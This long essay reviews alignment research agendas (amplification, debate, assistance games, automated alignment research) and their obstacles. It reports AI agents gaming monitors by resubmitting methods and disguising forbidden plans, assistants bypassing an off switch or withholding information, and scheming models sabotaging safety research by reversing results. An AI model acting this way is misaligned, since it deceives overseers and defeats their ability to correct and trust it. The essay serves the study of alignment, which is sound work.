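Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant also saved them a significant number of actions. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed similar ones.

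This is mostly a test of a better model of people. The closest test of a wrong model came when Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tried it with all the others. Assistants trained with rational builders did worst, so a wrong model makes an assistant less useful. But the researchers measured how much of the house got built and how many actions the simulated person needed. They didn't try to make an assistant confident of the wrong goal and then test whether anyone could correct it.

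The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues gave participants the blueprint, so the researchers knew the goal behind every recorded action and could learn how people turn goals into actions. If a participant had decided halfway through that the house needed a bigger window, the change would have counted as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty arises because nobody has such a record of people's goals outside the laboratory.

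### When neither side sees everything

Both players in the Minecraft game can see every block on the site. In other settings, a person and a robot often know different things, and then even a perfect model of a perfectly rational person may not be enough to make the robot defer.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

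| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2 it is worth +2 on average, so the user agrees. The average result over all four cases is 1.

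They can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. So the best possible assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though its goals are identical to the user's and the user never makes a mistake.

One remedy is for the assistant to tell the user everything it has seen, so that it can safely leave every decision to the user. But Garber and colleagues proved that limited communication can make the best assistant defer less than it would with none. Giving the user more information can also make it defer less.

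*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes three reasons an assistant may have to hide things from a person even when it shares their goals. One is that it may use what it shows or hides to signal something only it knows. Another is that it may want to learn what the person wants by seeing what they choose with less information, though this reason disappears if the person can simply tell it.

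The third reason comes from the model of human error. Suppose treatment A is better than treatment B by either 1 point or 10, with equal probability, and that a patient chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If the patient learns that the difference is only 1, they pick the worse treatment about 27% of the time. If they know only that A is better by 5.5 on average, they pick the worse one less than 1% of the time. The assistant therefore gets better results by withholding the details, an incentive introduced by replacing a rational human with a more realistic, fallible one.

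### Do language models already know what people want?

Language models are a kind of model of people that hardly existed when researchers proposed assistance games. They have learned from enormous amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise each other's behaviour. When asked about Alice, a language model can suggest that she cares about her paper and is procrastinating. The text contains many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour alone, and nobody had to list them.

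*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) used language models in this way to play an assistance game. The assistant lists several things a user might mean by a request and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then predicts how the user would answer various questions, and asks one only if the answer is likely to be worth the user's trouble. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

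The simulated users differed from the assistant's model of them, so this study tests the effect of a wrong model more directly than the Minecraft study does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that their method is reasonably robust to such errors. But language models can share misconceptions about people, and the researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

Matthew Barnett has argued that the success of language models should change how people think about the older alignment problem of specifying a function that reflects what people value. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they used to, given that GPT-4 follows instructions and respects moral limits fairly well. Barnett believes that they once considered this problem important and unsolved, and that language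 models have come close to providing such a function, because developers can describe an outcome to a model and ask how good it would be.

Everyone in the dispute expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and Barnett insists he is not accusing MIRI of having thought otherwise. His side argues that people can now get a usable approximation of those values from a system that isn't powerful enough to be dangerous.

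His critics reply that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes very well. On this view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes it hard to get an AI system to care about them. A system's answers to moral questions don't show what it will pursue. False beliefs also tend to lead to failed predictions, which training can correct, but nothing in the world corrects a system for valuing the wrong thing.

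Barnett accepts the distinction but answers that having the function makes the remaining task simpler, because developers only have to make a system care about the function's output. He also doesn't think human survival requires the function to capture everything humanity would want after ideal reflection.

Barnett's point is stronger for assistance games than for alignment in general. An assistance game already assumes a robot that acts on its best estimate of what people want. The missing step was a way to get a good estimate, and a language model could supply much of that. The critics' point then applies to the assumption that the robot will act on the estimate, since Russell and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on whether anyone knows how to build such a robot.

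A language model learns mainly from what people write, so its estimate probably repeats the mistakes most people make. If developers ask it whether a city plan would serve the residents well, it may only predict what well-informed people would say, like the human simulator in ELK. That is probably good enough for choosing milk, but it is much less reassuring if a powerful system searches millions of plans for the one with the highest score.

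*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that there may be no true reward function for what a person wants. This would follow if, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, some human values can't be compared on a single scale. A robot in an assistance game can be uncertain about which reward function is correct, but it can't represent the possibility that none is. Better data about people would not change this, although a single scale may still be a tolerable approximation for many everyday tasks.

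### Was this plan ever reclassified?

Assistance games don't fit the pattern of reclassification very well. Critics identified a specific obstacle within about a year of the 2016 proposal. But the proposers don't seem to have regarded the model of the human as a minor detail, since "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) had already listed misspecification as future work.

Russell and Dragan, who helped propose the approach, did not abandon it and are among the researchers behind AssistanceZero. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gave efficient methods for a person and an assistant who play repeatedly and have to learn how to communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identified games in which the robot can work out the goal from a single step, because the person picks an action that reveals it. This works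 only if the robot is right that the person is choosing actions to teach it, so it still depends on the model of the human.

The plan has moved, at most, from blocked towards hard. By the worst-case standard, it is still blocked, because nobody knows how to build a model of people whose remaining errors are sure to be harmless, and Skalse and Abate's theorems show why steadily improving the model doesn't guarantee this. By the empirical standard, it looks more like engineering than it did in 2017, at least for tasks where people can easily tell whether the robot has understood them.

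## Were the obstacles new, or known and underrated?

In all three cases, someone had pointed out the obstacle, at least roughly, by the end of the year the plan appeared. It took longer for anyone to decide that it mattered more than the other difficulties.

| | Iterated amplification | Debate | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the proposal | 2016 | 2018 | 2016 |
| Somebody had mentioned the obstacle by | 2016 | 2018 | 2016 |
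| Researchers treated it as central from | 2018 (Christiano privately), 2019 in print | 2020 | 2017 (critics) |
| What changed minds | Thought experiments | Trials with human debaters | A formal counterexample and a theorem |
| Status in 2026 | No worst-case solution; ARC's new approach works only on untrained networks | Proven protocols for arguments that tolerate errors; a proven limit on the rest | Useful in Minecraft; no model of people whose errors are sure to be harmless |

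The table simplifies the history. The private date for amplification comes from what Christiano remembered three years later. The researchers who proposed assistance games already knew about the problem, so the formal results of 2017 may not have changed their minds.

### What Christiano knew about amplification, and when

In 2021, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano what had changed his view of amplification. Shah recalled an early objection that the method would struggle to translate between two languages if everyone splitting up the work spoke only one of them. An overseer who speaks only English can have assistants look up words in a dictionary, but a good translator also relies on a feel for the other language that comes from years of reading it, and no short question can draw that out. Shah thought this example dated from about 2016, and he saw Christiano's 2020 account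 of inaccessible information as mostly a clearer, more general version of the same objection.

Christiano remembered discussing the example at a workshop, probably in 2016. He believed then that the learning could happen inside the tree of questions, with copies of the model working through the data themselves, but he considered keeping that learning aligned a big problem. Until mid-2017 he thought that something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients, and he described his later essays as largely catching up in public with his earlier change of view.

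He also denied that he was returning to theory because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready. He had left theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was going back for various reasons. The obstacle redirected his theoretical work, but by his own account it wasn't why he returned to theory.

Yudkowsky had challenged amplification from outside in March 2018, with a long list of objections that Christiano answered point by point. One objection was about work that no member of a team understands. Yudkowsky imagined copies of a model that each run for one day, starting out with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus and can't be explained with an everyday metaphor. He suspected that they could do it only by carrying out steps of a larger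 program that none of them understood, in which case their good intentions would not affect what the program did.

Christiano replied that the two of them disagreed about how far thinking can be split up. He hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment. The puzzles in the 2018 amplification paper couldn't settle it because they came with a ready-made way to split them up.

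Another objection came closer to the problem that eventually arose. Testers can easily check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but it is harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Christiano answered that a smarter overseer with some insight into the system's thinking should be able to spot such side effects, which is the informed oversight problem again. Separately, he would look for situations in which the system was especially likely to fail. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

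Christiano had already named the part that later held up the agenda. But Yudkowsky's list included many other difficulties, such as the computation needed to imitate people exactly, which in one version of the scheme meant a millionfold slowdown. A reader in 2018 would have had trouble telling which objection would matter most. Yudkowsky thought the approach couldn't produce a powerful aligned system unless somebody already had one, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

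### Ten reasons to worry about debate

The 2018 paper on debate gives ten reasons to worry, two of which are closely related to the obfuscated arguments problem. One is that no practical system will play perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters who play nearly perfectly would at least try to be honest, but called this hope far from a solid argument.

The other involves simulations with random outcomes. Suppose a debater has to describe a typical year's weather in a place where one day in ten is hot. A liar could describe a year in which every day is hot. A judge who checks any single day would find it plausible, but if the days are independent, such a year has a probability of 1 in 10³⁶⁵. An honest opponent could expose this lie by counting the hot days, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such a giveaway always exists and left the problem open.

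In the online discussion of Irving and colleagues' paper, readers added objections. Alice might run an expensive calculation before the debate and lie about the result, and Bob couldn't check it in time. Bob could also unfairly exploit an honest Alice who relies on many weak pieces of evidence. Even if her confidence is right on average, she will be too confident about some of them. Bob can pick half of her points, spend twice as long on each, and attack whichever turns out worst. Irving replied to a related question that he too was dissatisfied with the current picture of near-perfect debates, and that it needed a lot of thought and experiment.

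These worries may have seemed manageable because debate had a defence against liars. If the same model plays both sides, developers can let each debater see the other's internal activity. The 2018 paper argued that this would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Seeing the other side's internal activity doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because the debater making the argument doesn't know which step is false either.

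In the same discussion, Christiano said his main argument for debate in 2015 had been that a clever opponent could steer the debate towards an error that training by amplification might never reach because it was deep in a tree of questions. The trials with people also undermined this argument, because in the physics debates the honest side knew there was an error but couldn't steer the debate towards it.

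Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier. The trials suggested that liars might have a fairly general strategy, and that the problem was not limited to certain circumstances. Outsiders could not easily compare this finding with the early warning, because the link to the warning led to a private document.

Barnes has since argued that such experiments need well-trained judges who engage deeply, and a demanding standard, such as reaching the right answer very reliably. Many experiments test only whether a method does significantly better than a baseline. If debate had raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 75%, it would have passed that weaker test, and the team would have had less reason to study the false arguments that still won.

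### Paying for criticism

Christiano also tried to buy objections. In 2018 he offered prizes for criticisms of amplification, and he paid out $10,000:

- Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post and the discussion around it, on how hard it is to learn corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, from small pieces of work.
- Eric Langlois received $3,000 for an argument that making the system resistant to manipulation is harder than it looks.
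- William Saunders received $2,000 for a clear explanation of a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

Langlois considered a version of amplification in which each copy of the model receives only a small part of the input, to prevent anyone from corrupting it with a cleverly written message. He pointed out that many copies passing small messages can together carry out any computation. An attacker could therefore send an input that the whole system runs as a program, even though no single copy receives anything that looks odd. Hackers already do something similar when they string together harmless fragments of a program's own code.

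When Christiano explained the awards, he didn't mention knowledge that the overseer can't reach, but someone raised a version of it in the same discussion. People sometimes solve a hard problem when an idea comes to them after months of thought. They can't observe how their minds produced the idea, so it is unclear how an overseer would split that work into questions.

Christiano thought this was the same case as translation. He said he was trying to match particular training methods, and that copying human expertise raised different problems, which might not all have clean answers. The critic asked whether this was cheating, then changed the example so that a system trained by reinforcement learning had the insights on its own. Christiano said that amplification could then learn to have them too, and that the difficult part would be doing so without introducing harmful optimisation.

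"Inaccessible Information" (2020) was harder to answer in this way. It describes knowledge that a model gains from ordinary training on video, where there is no human skill to copy, and explains why amplification can't reproduce the search that found that knowledge.

To be convincing, a criticism submitted for the 2018 prize had to support the conclusion that nobody would find a way around the problem. One reader observed that this meant ruling out every possible solution to a problem that had so far been defined only informally. Christiano said he wasn't asking for rigour. He later reported that the process had clarified his thinking and shown him where he could explain his work better. The 2022 ELK contest also mostly covered ideas that its organisers already knew. Both results suggest that outsiders are better at sharpening known objections than at identifying which one is a reason to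 stop.

### Why the early warnings settled so little

Christiano told Shah that the problem with very large trees of questions should have been obvious in advance, but that too many things might have been broken for each to get the attention it deserved. The ten worries about debate are an example. Later experiments supported several others on the list, including biased judges and unstable training, and nobody in 2018 had a good way to rank them.

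It was also unclear what a safe system needed. In 2016 and 2017, Christiano had only a vague idea of informed oversight and hadn't worked out which parts were hard or even necessary. He had to work through a great many examples before he felt confident, and by 2021 it all seemed obvious to him. His move to applied work in 2016 slowed this down.

He sees something similar in computer security. Theorists can usually describe how someone might break a practical system, and he would expect them to have done so before anyone built it. The weaknesses remain mostly because people have other priorities.

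On this evidence, the obstacles were known and underrated, but early descriptions of them gave researchers no guidance on what to do differently. The warning that "translation will be hard" was a reason to doubt amplification. Researchers had no reason to look for another algorithm until 2020, when a worked case showed that the obvious repairs fail.

### The forecasts

Christiano often put numbers on his optimism, so some of it can be checked. In August 2019, he told AI Impacts there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance. In March 2021, he guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. That December, ARC wrote in *ARC is hiring* (2021) that its odds of achieving the worst-case goal were perhaps 50-50. It saw several possible approaches and no clear account of a fundamental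 obstacle that would make them fail.

These estimates have no deadline, so nobody can score them yet. One forecast with a deadline came from Christiano and colleagues, who were optimistic that they would make significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

By then, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had run its contest and turned to heuristic arguments. In June 2023, its *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* still cited the ELK report as the description of the theory team's high-level agenda. The forecast looks too optimistic, because nearly four years after the deadline there is no solution and no agreed explanation of why one is out of reach, though a generous judge could count heuristic arguments as significant progress.

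The reasoning behind it may still be sound. Christiano told AI Impacts that if someone made up algorithm problems at random, many would be impossible. Of the possible ones, many would take a year of effort, and many of the rest would take ten or a hundred. He gave factoring large numbers as a rare example of a problem that people have worked on for a very long time with only gradual improvement. ELK is not quite five years old and few people have worked on it, so its record so far is compatible with this view. He had also expected a failed search to at least turn up simple "hard cases" where misalignment feels inevitable, and ARC's counterexamples are a fair start on those.

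### What the three guarantees assumed

Each plan came with a serious argument that it would work, and each argument relied on something that no real system has:

- Amplification preserves the overseer's aims from round to round if the overseer can reach everything the model knows.
- Debate rewards the truth if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the original framework as assuming that an honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.
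- A robot in an assistance game defers to people when it should if its model of them is correct.

Engineers often use idealisations like these. They may design a bridge with equations that treat steel as perfectly uniform, and the bridge stands because slightly uneven steel makes it only slightly weaker. The three alignment guarantees can fail much more suddenly. An overseer who knows nearly everything may still not know about the one back door that matters. Debaters with large but limited computing power can't settle much of what debaters with unlimited power could. A robot that is wrong by 0.001 about how much someone discounts the future can end up with a completely wrong goal.

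This helps explain why the plans looked like engineering. More work brings a real system closer to the ideal, so it is natural to assume that the result also gets closer to the guarantee. Barnes and Christiano did not expect debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they hoped that trained models could manage without it. They later called this hope overly optimistic.

### Three questions to ask of any plan

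1. What does the guarantee idealise, and how much of it survives if the ideal is only nearly true?
2. Does the evidence come only from cases that the overseer can check?
3. Is there a known counterexample, or a lower bound?

A lower bound is a proof that no method of a certain kind can do a job with less than a given amount of work.

Somebody could have asked these questions about debate in 2018. The guarantee idealised the debaters' computing power. The experiment used pictures of digits whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Nobody had a counterexample in ordinary language, although the problem with chance in simulations was close to one. These answers would have been reason to distrust the guarantee, but they wouldn't have been enough to predict what people later did with Bernoulli's principle.

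The second question needs some judgement, because researchers can only test cases that somebody can check. In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued to Christiano that people are bad at getting feedback on abstract problems like alignment, and that methods that work in the lab will break by default in more complex real environments. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way nobody intended, before it became dangerous. He recommended methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic.

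So it matters whether there is a reason for the unchecked cases to come out differently. ELK has such a reason, because a reporter that says what people would believe passes every check people can make. Christiano gave another example in the same conversation. If human evaluators train a system not to seize control, the system may learn to avoid only what they can notice, and the failure then appears only once it is past human level.

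A "no" to the third question is weak evidence. Christiano knew of no specific obstacle to his repaired version of amplification in July 2020, but by March 2021 he had described one himself. So it helps to ask who has looked for a counterexample, and for how long. A lower bound is more useful because it shows what a plan has to give up. The limit on debate, for example, shows that large arguments that can't survive a few errors have to be handled some other way.

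### How much three chosen cases can support

This comparison includes these three agendas because they ran into obstacles, so it can't show how often alignment plans do. A fair test would ask the three questions about every alignment proposal from the same years and check whether the answers predicted which ones ran into obstacles.

Ordinary training on human feedback is one exception to the lesson. It does badly on all three questions because it never had much of a guarantee, its evidence comes from tasks that people can judge, and Christiano's story about faked camera footage is a known counterexample. Yet developers have used it to build assistants that many people find useful. The questions can identify a plan that shouldn't be trusted with systems far beyond human ability, but they are little help in predicting how long the plan will be good enough.

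Hindsight makes the early warnings look better than they were. Every plan has probably had a critic who mentioned some fatal problem, and the translation example is memorable only because the later obstacle resembled it. A study that started from the objections people made in 2016 might find that most of the problems they raised never became obstacles.

The cases aren't independent either. Christiano helped propose both amplification and debate, and helped find the obstacle in each. He holds plans to the worst-case standard, and wrote in 2021 that he would most likely end up feeling that all the current algorithms failed it. A researcher who works this way will find obstacles in plans that would have worked in practice. Christiano thought Irving had never been as worried as he was about amplification's limits, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. The evidence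 against debate is less open to this objection, because people trying to win real arguments came up with the tactic.

A plan with a missing step may still be worth carrying out. Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that it would not necessarily be that damning to learn that no alignment method scales perfectly, because a method might still work almost all the time. In January 2021, a month after Barnes and Christiano published the obfuscated arguments problem, another researcher who had read about the problem and responded to it called debate probably the most exciting safety direction. He argued in part that systems that only answer questions would be enough for the most important uses of advanced AI, even if businesses preferred systems that act on their own.

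## Does automated alignment research lack a way to judge its own results?

It took a few people years to find the obstacles in these agendas. Many researchers now hope that AI systems will do most alignment research, including aligning stronger future systems.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets the goal as AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that building it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because a superintelligence people could trust could also do the research. He also worries that if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans probably won't finish in time.

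Much of this plan looks hard mainly in execution. Models already read papers, write code and run experiments, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

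The researchers had the correct labels, so they could score each attempt as soon as it finished. It is much less clear what happens when no such score exists.

### Ten failures that come with a score

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour. They include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, and following instructions that someone has hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. One round went like this:

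1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then picks a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any results. A monitoring model checks that the code matches the paper and uses no test data.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program tests the model on three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, and posts the result for all the agents to see.

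The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. If the original model scored 60% on a benchmark and the retrained one scored 90%, the method had closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 81% of one gap and 1% of the other gets √(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09, while an ordinary average would give it 0.41.

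For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods generally still worked on larger models and in simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

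The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The humans had about four ideas per failure and couldn't try again after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts per failure, so it probably includes some luck. It may matter more for the plan that agents starting from a human's idea did no better than agents choosing their own direction. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

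The monitors caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

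The "well-characterized" failures in the study's title are ones that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight and ELK. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days, and a half-hour training run would not reveal them. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks.

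### Choosing between safety proposals

Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth starting. The agents in the August study did this well enough without human ideas, but they received a score soon after each choice.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research proposals without a score to rely on. A model wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that the same researcher rated at least two points apart with strong confidence. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and the model being tested has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

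| Who chose | Number of pairs | Agreement with the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, thinking briefly | 92 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5, thinking as long as it could | 92 | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, only pairs that answer different questions | 74 | 69% |
| Other researchers | 85 | 77% |
| Other researchers, only pairs where one person rated both | 50 | 83% |

Fable 5 was the best of 19 models, and the worst scored about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

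In their online summary of *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues write that future models could close the gap. They cite Fable 5, which scored better on pairs that answer different questions and was the only model that consistently improved when given longer to think.

The comparison with people is a little unfair. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader noted that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues from outside their pair only 53% of the time, which is also close to guessing. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked things over. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

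The 77% human baseline measures how often researchers agree with each other, not how often they are right, because nobody carried out the proposals. If a model correctly disagreed with all ten researchers, TASTE would still mark it wrong.

### What people can evaluate

Carlsmith lists several ways in which AI systems could be capable of excellent alignment research and still not deliver it:

- The systems may be scheming, which means secretly pursuing power for goals of their own, and so sabotage the research or hold back their best work.
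- Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few examples of good research to train on.
- Developers may not do the tedious work of adapting the systems to the task.
- People may be unable to tell good research from bad, so they can't train or select for it.

He focuses mostly on evaluation and first considers systems that aren't scheming. Even these may learn to cheat on tests or tell their evaluators what they want to hear. They may also produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

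People can evaluate a piece of research directly, or they can evaluate whoever produced it. With a human colleague they usually do some of both, because they have good reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to believe this of an AI system, so they have to lean more heavily on the research itself. How well that works depends on the kind of research:

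| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work with a clear metric | They check whether the number improved | Making a model less sycophantic |
| Ordinary empirical science | They interpret experiments, make predictions and test them | Studying the internal workings of a network |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | The original papers on amplification and debate |

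Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds because people have a good record of evaluating physics and biology. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and forecasting, where disagreements can last for centuries. He expects that making superintelligence safe will also require conceptual work, if only to combine many experimental results into one judgement about whether a system is safe.

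The worst outcome of automated alignment research may be systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, which leave developers confident that they have aligned a system when they haven't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two other failures. In one, AI systems sabotage the research, so the danger comes from their intentions. In the other, people and AI systems together find no solution, but developers at least know that they don't have one. The paper argues that unnoticed errors can produce false confidence even if no AI system is scheming.

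Researchers will struggle to prevent this by reading everything. The August study alone produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact and argues that researchers need tools to inspect such runs and work out whether their results are useful.

### Is this the gap that stopped amplification?

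There are good reasons to think better graders could close this gap. Amplification needed an overseer who could keep up with a model however capable it became, whereas automated research, at least to begin with, only needs evaluators who can recognise work at the level of the best human experts. Human experts already do this for one another.

Some of the models' mistakes on *TASTE* also look easy to fix. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

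Carlsmith adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, because they also want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate, such as designing products and looking for cancer treatments. If AI systems can do empirical alignment research, they can also run many experiments on methods of evaluation. For example, they might test debate in fields where the answers are known, before anyone relies on it for conceptual work.

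However, a better grader in this sense is one that agrees with experts more often. A model trained to predict safety researchers' ratings perfectly would approve any mistake those researchers share. It would be the human simulator from ELK, applied to research papers instead of a video of a diamond.

The reasons researchers in TASTE disagreed give a rough idea of how much careful reading can achieve. In 32% of cases, the text was confusing, or someone had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work. AI assistance could probably fix most of these problems. But in 44%, the researchers weighed things like importance and novelty differently, or they had different expectations about how future AI systems would behave or how well a technique would work, which rereading can't settle when the system doesn't exist yet.

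The main ways to help people judge research they can't judge alone are to split it into parts and to have AI systems debate it, so the limits of amplification and debate also apply here. Carlsmith compares this to asking a huge team of random online workers to evaluate a new result in string theory, and he doubts they would manage it even if the work were split into small pieces and AI systems debated it for them.

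The two gaps differ, though. In ELK, the model has the information that the diamond is gone, and the difficulty is getting it to report this. With a proposal for aligning future systems, the AI doing the research may also lack the information needed to judge whether the proposal works. A perfect solution to ELK would expose deliberate sabotage but not a mistake the AI had not detected.

Finding the flaw in a conceptual proposal can take years, even when knowledgeable critics read it closely, as happened with amplification and debate. Automated researchers could produce hundreds of proposals of that quality in a week, but people could not evaluate them any faster unless the same systems could reliably find the flaws.

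Getting models to judge research as well as today's experts is probably hard but possible. Getting reliable judgements where the experts themselves would be wrong and no experiment can correct them looks like a separate problem, and nobody yet knows how to solve it. Whether that blocks the plan to automate alignment research depends on how much conceptual work the plan needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level automated researchers without major conceptual advances.

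### Using each model to align the next

Supporters of the plan can also argue that it can proceed in small steps. An aligned model can help people check a slightly stronger one, which then helps with the next, much like the chain of overseers in amplification. A reader of Evan Hubinger's 2025 essay on why alignment remains unsolved defended this view, saying that current models already behave well, so the chain can start with them. He added that a new model is weaker than its predecessor for most of its training, so developers can give it good values while the older model can still check them.

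He supported this with sandwiching experiments, a kind of test Christiano had suggested. In these, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and their answers are checked against those of experts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without it.

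This shows that people can get useful knowledge from a source they don't fully trust. But the assistant made ordinary mistakes and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and the experiment didn't go on to train a model on the people's answers. It also needed questions to which somebody knew the answer, so, like the August study, it tests the plan only where people can check the result.

Chen and colleagues have more direct evidence. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score to 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore do much of this work for a stronger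 one, at least when the two are close in ability and the audit can detect the failures.

Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and that it has a reasonable chance of working. He also thinks that current models are quite well aligned. But he worries that developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. When a model has gone wrong, its misbehaviour has usually been blatant enough for anyone to recognise. He expects more capable models to go wrong in ways that are harder to spot, especially if developers train them on long tasks that reward acquiring resources and influence.

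He is most worried about sabotage of safety research. Even a misaligned model that couldn't take over the world itself could help build a successor that shared its goals instead of people's, perhaps just by reversing the sign of a few experimental results. Another reader replied that developers can cross-check the research and set traps, and that monitors could read the extensive reasoning a model would then need to avoid getting caught.

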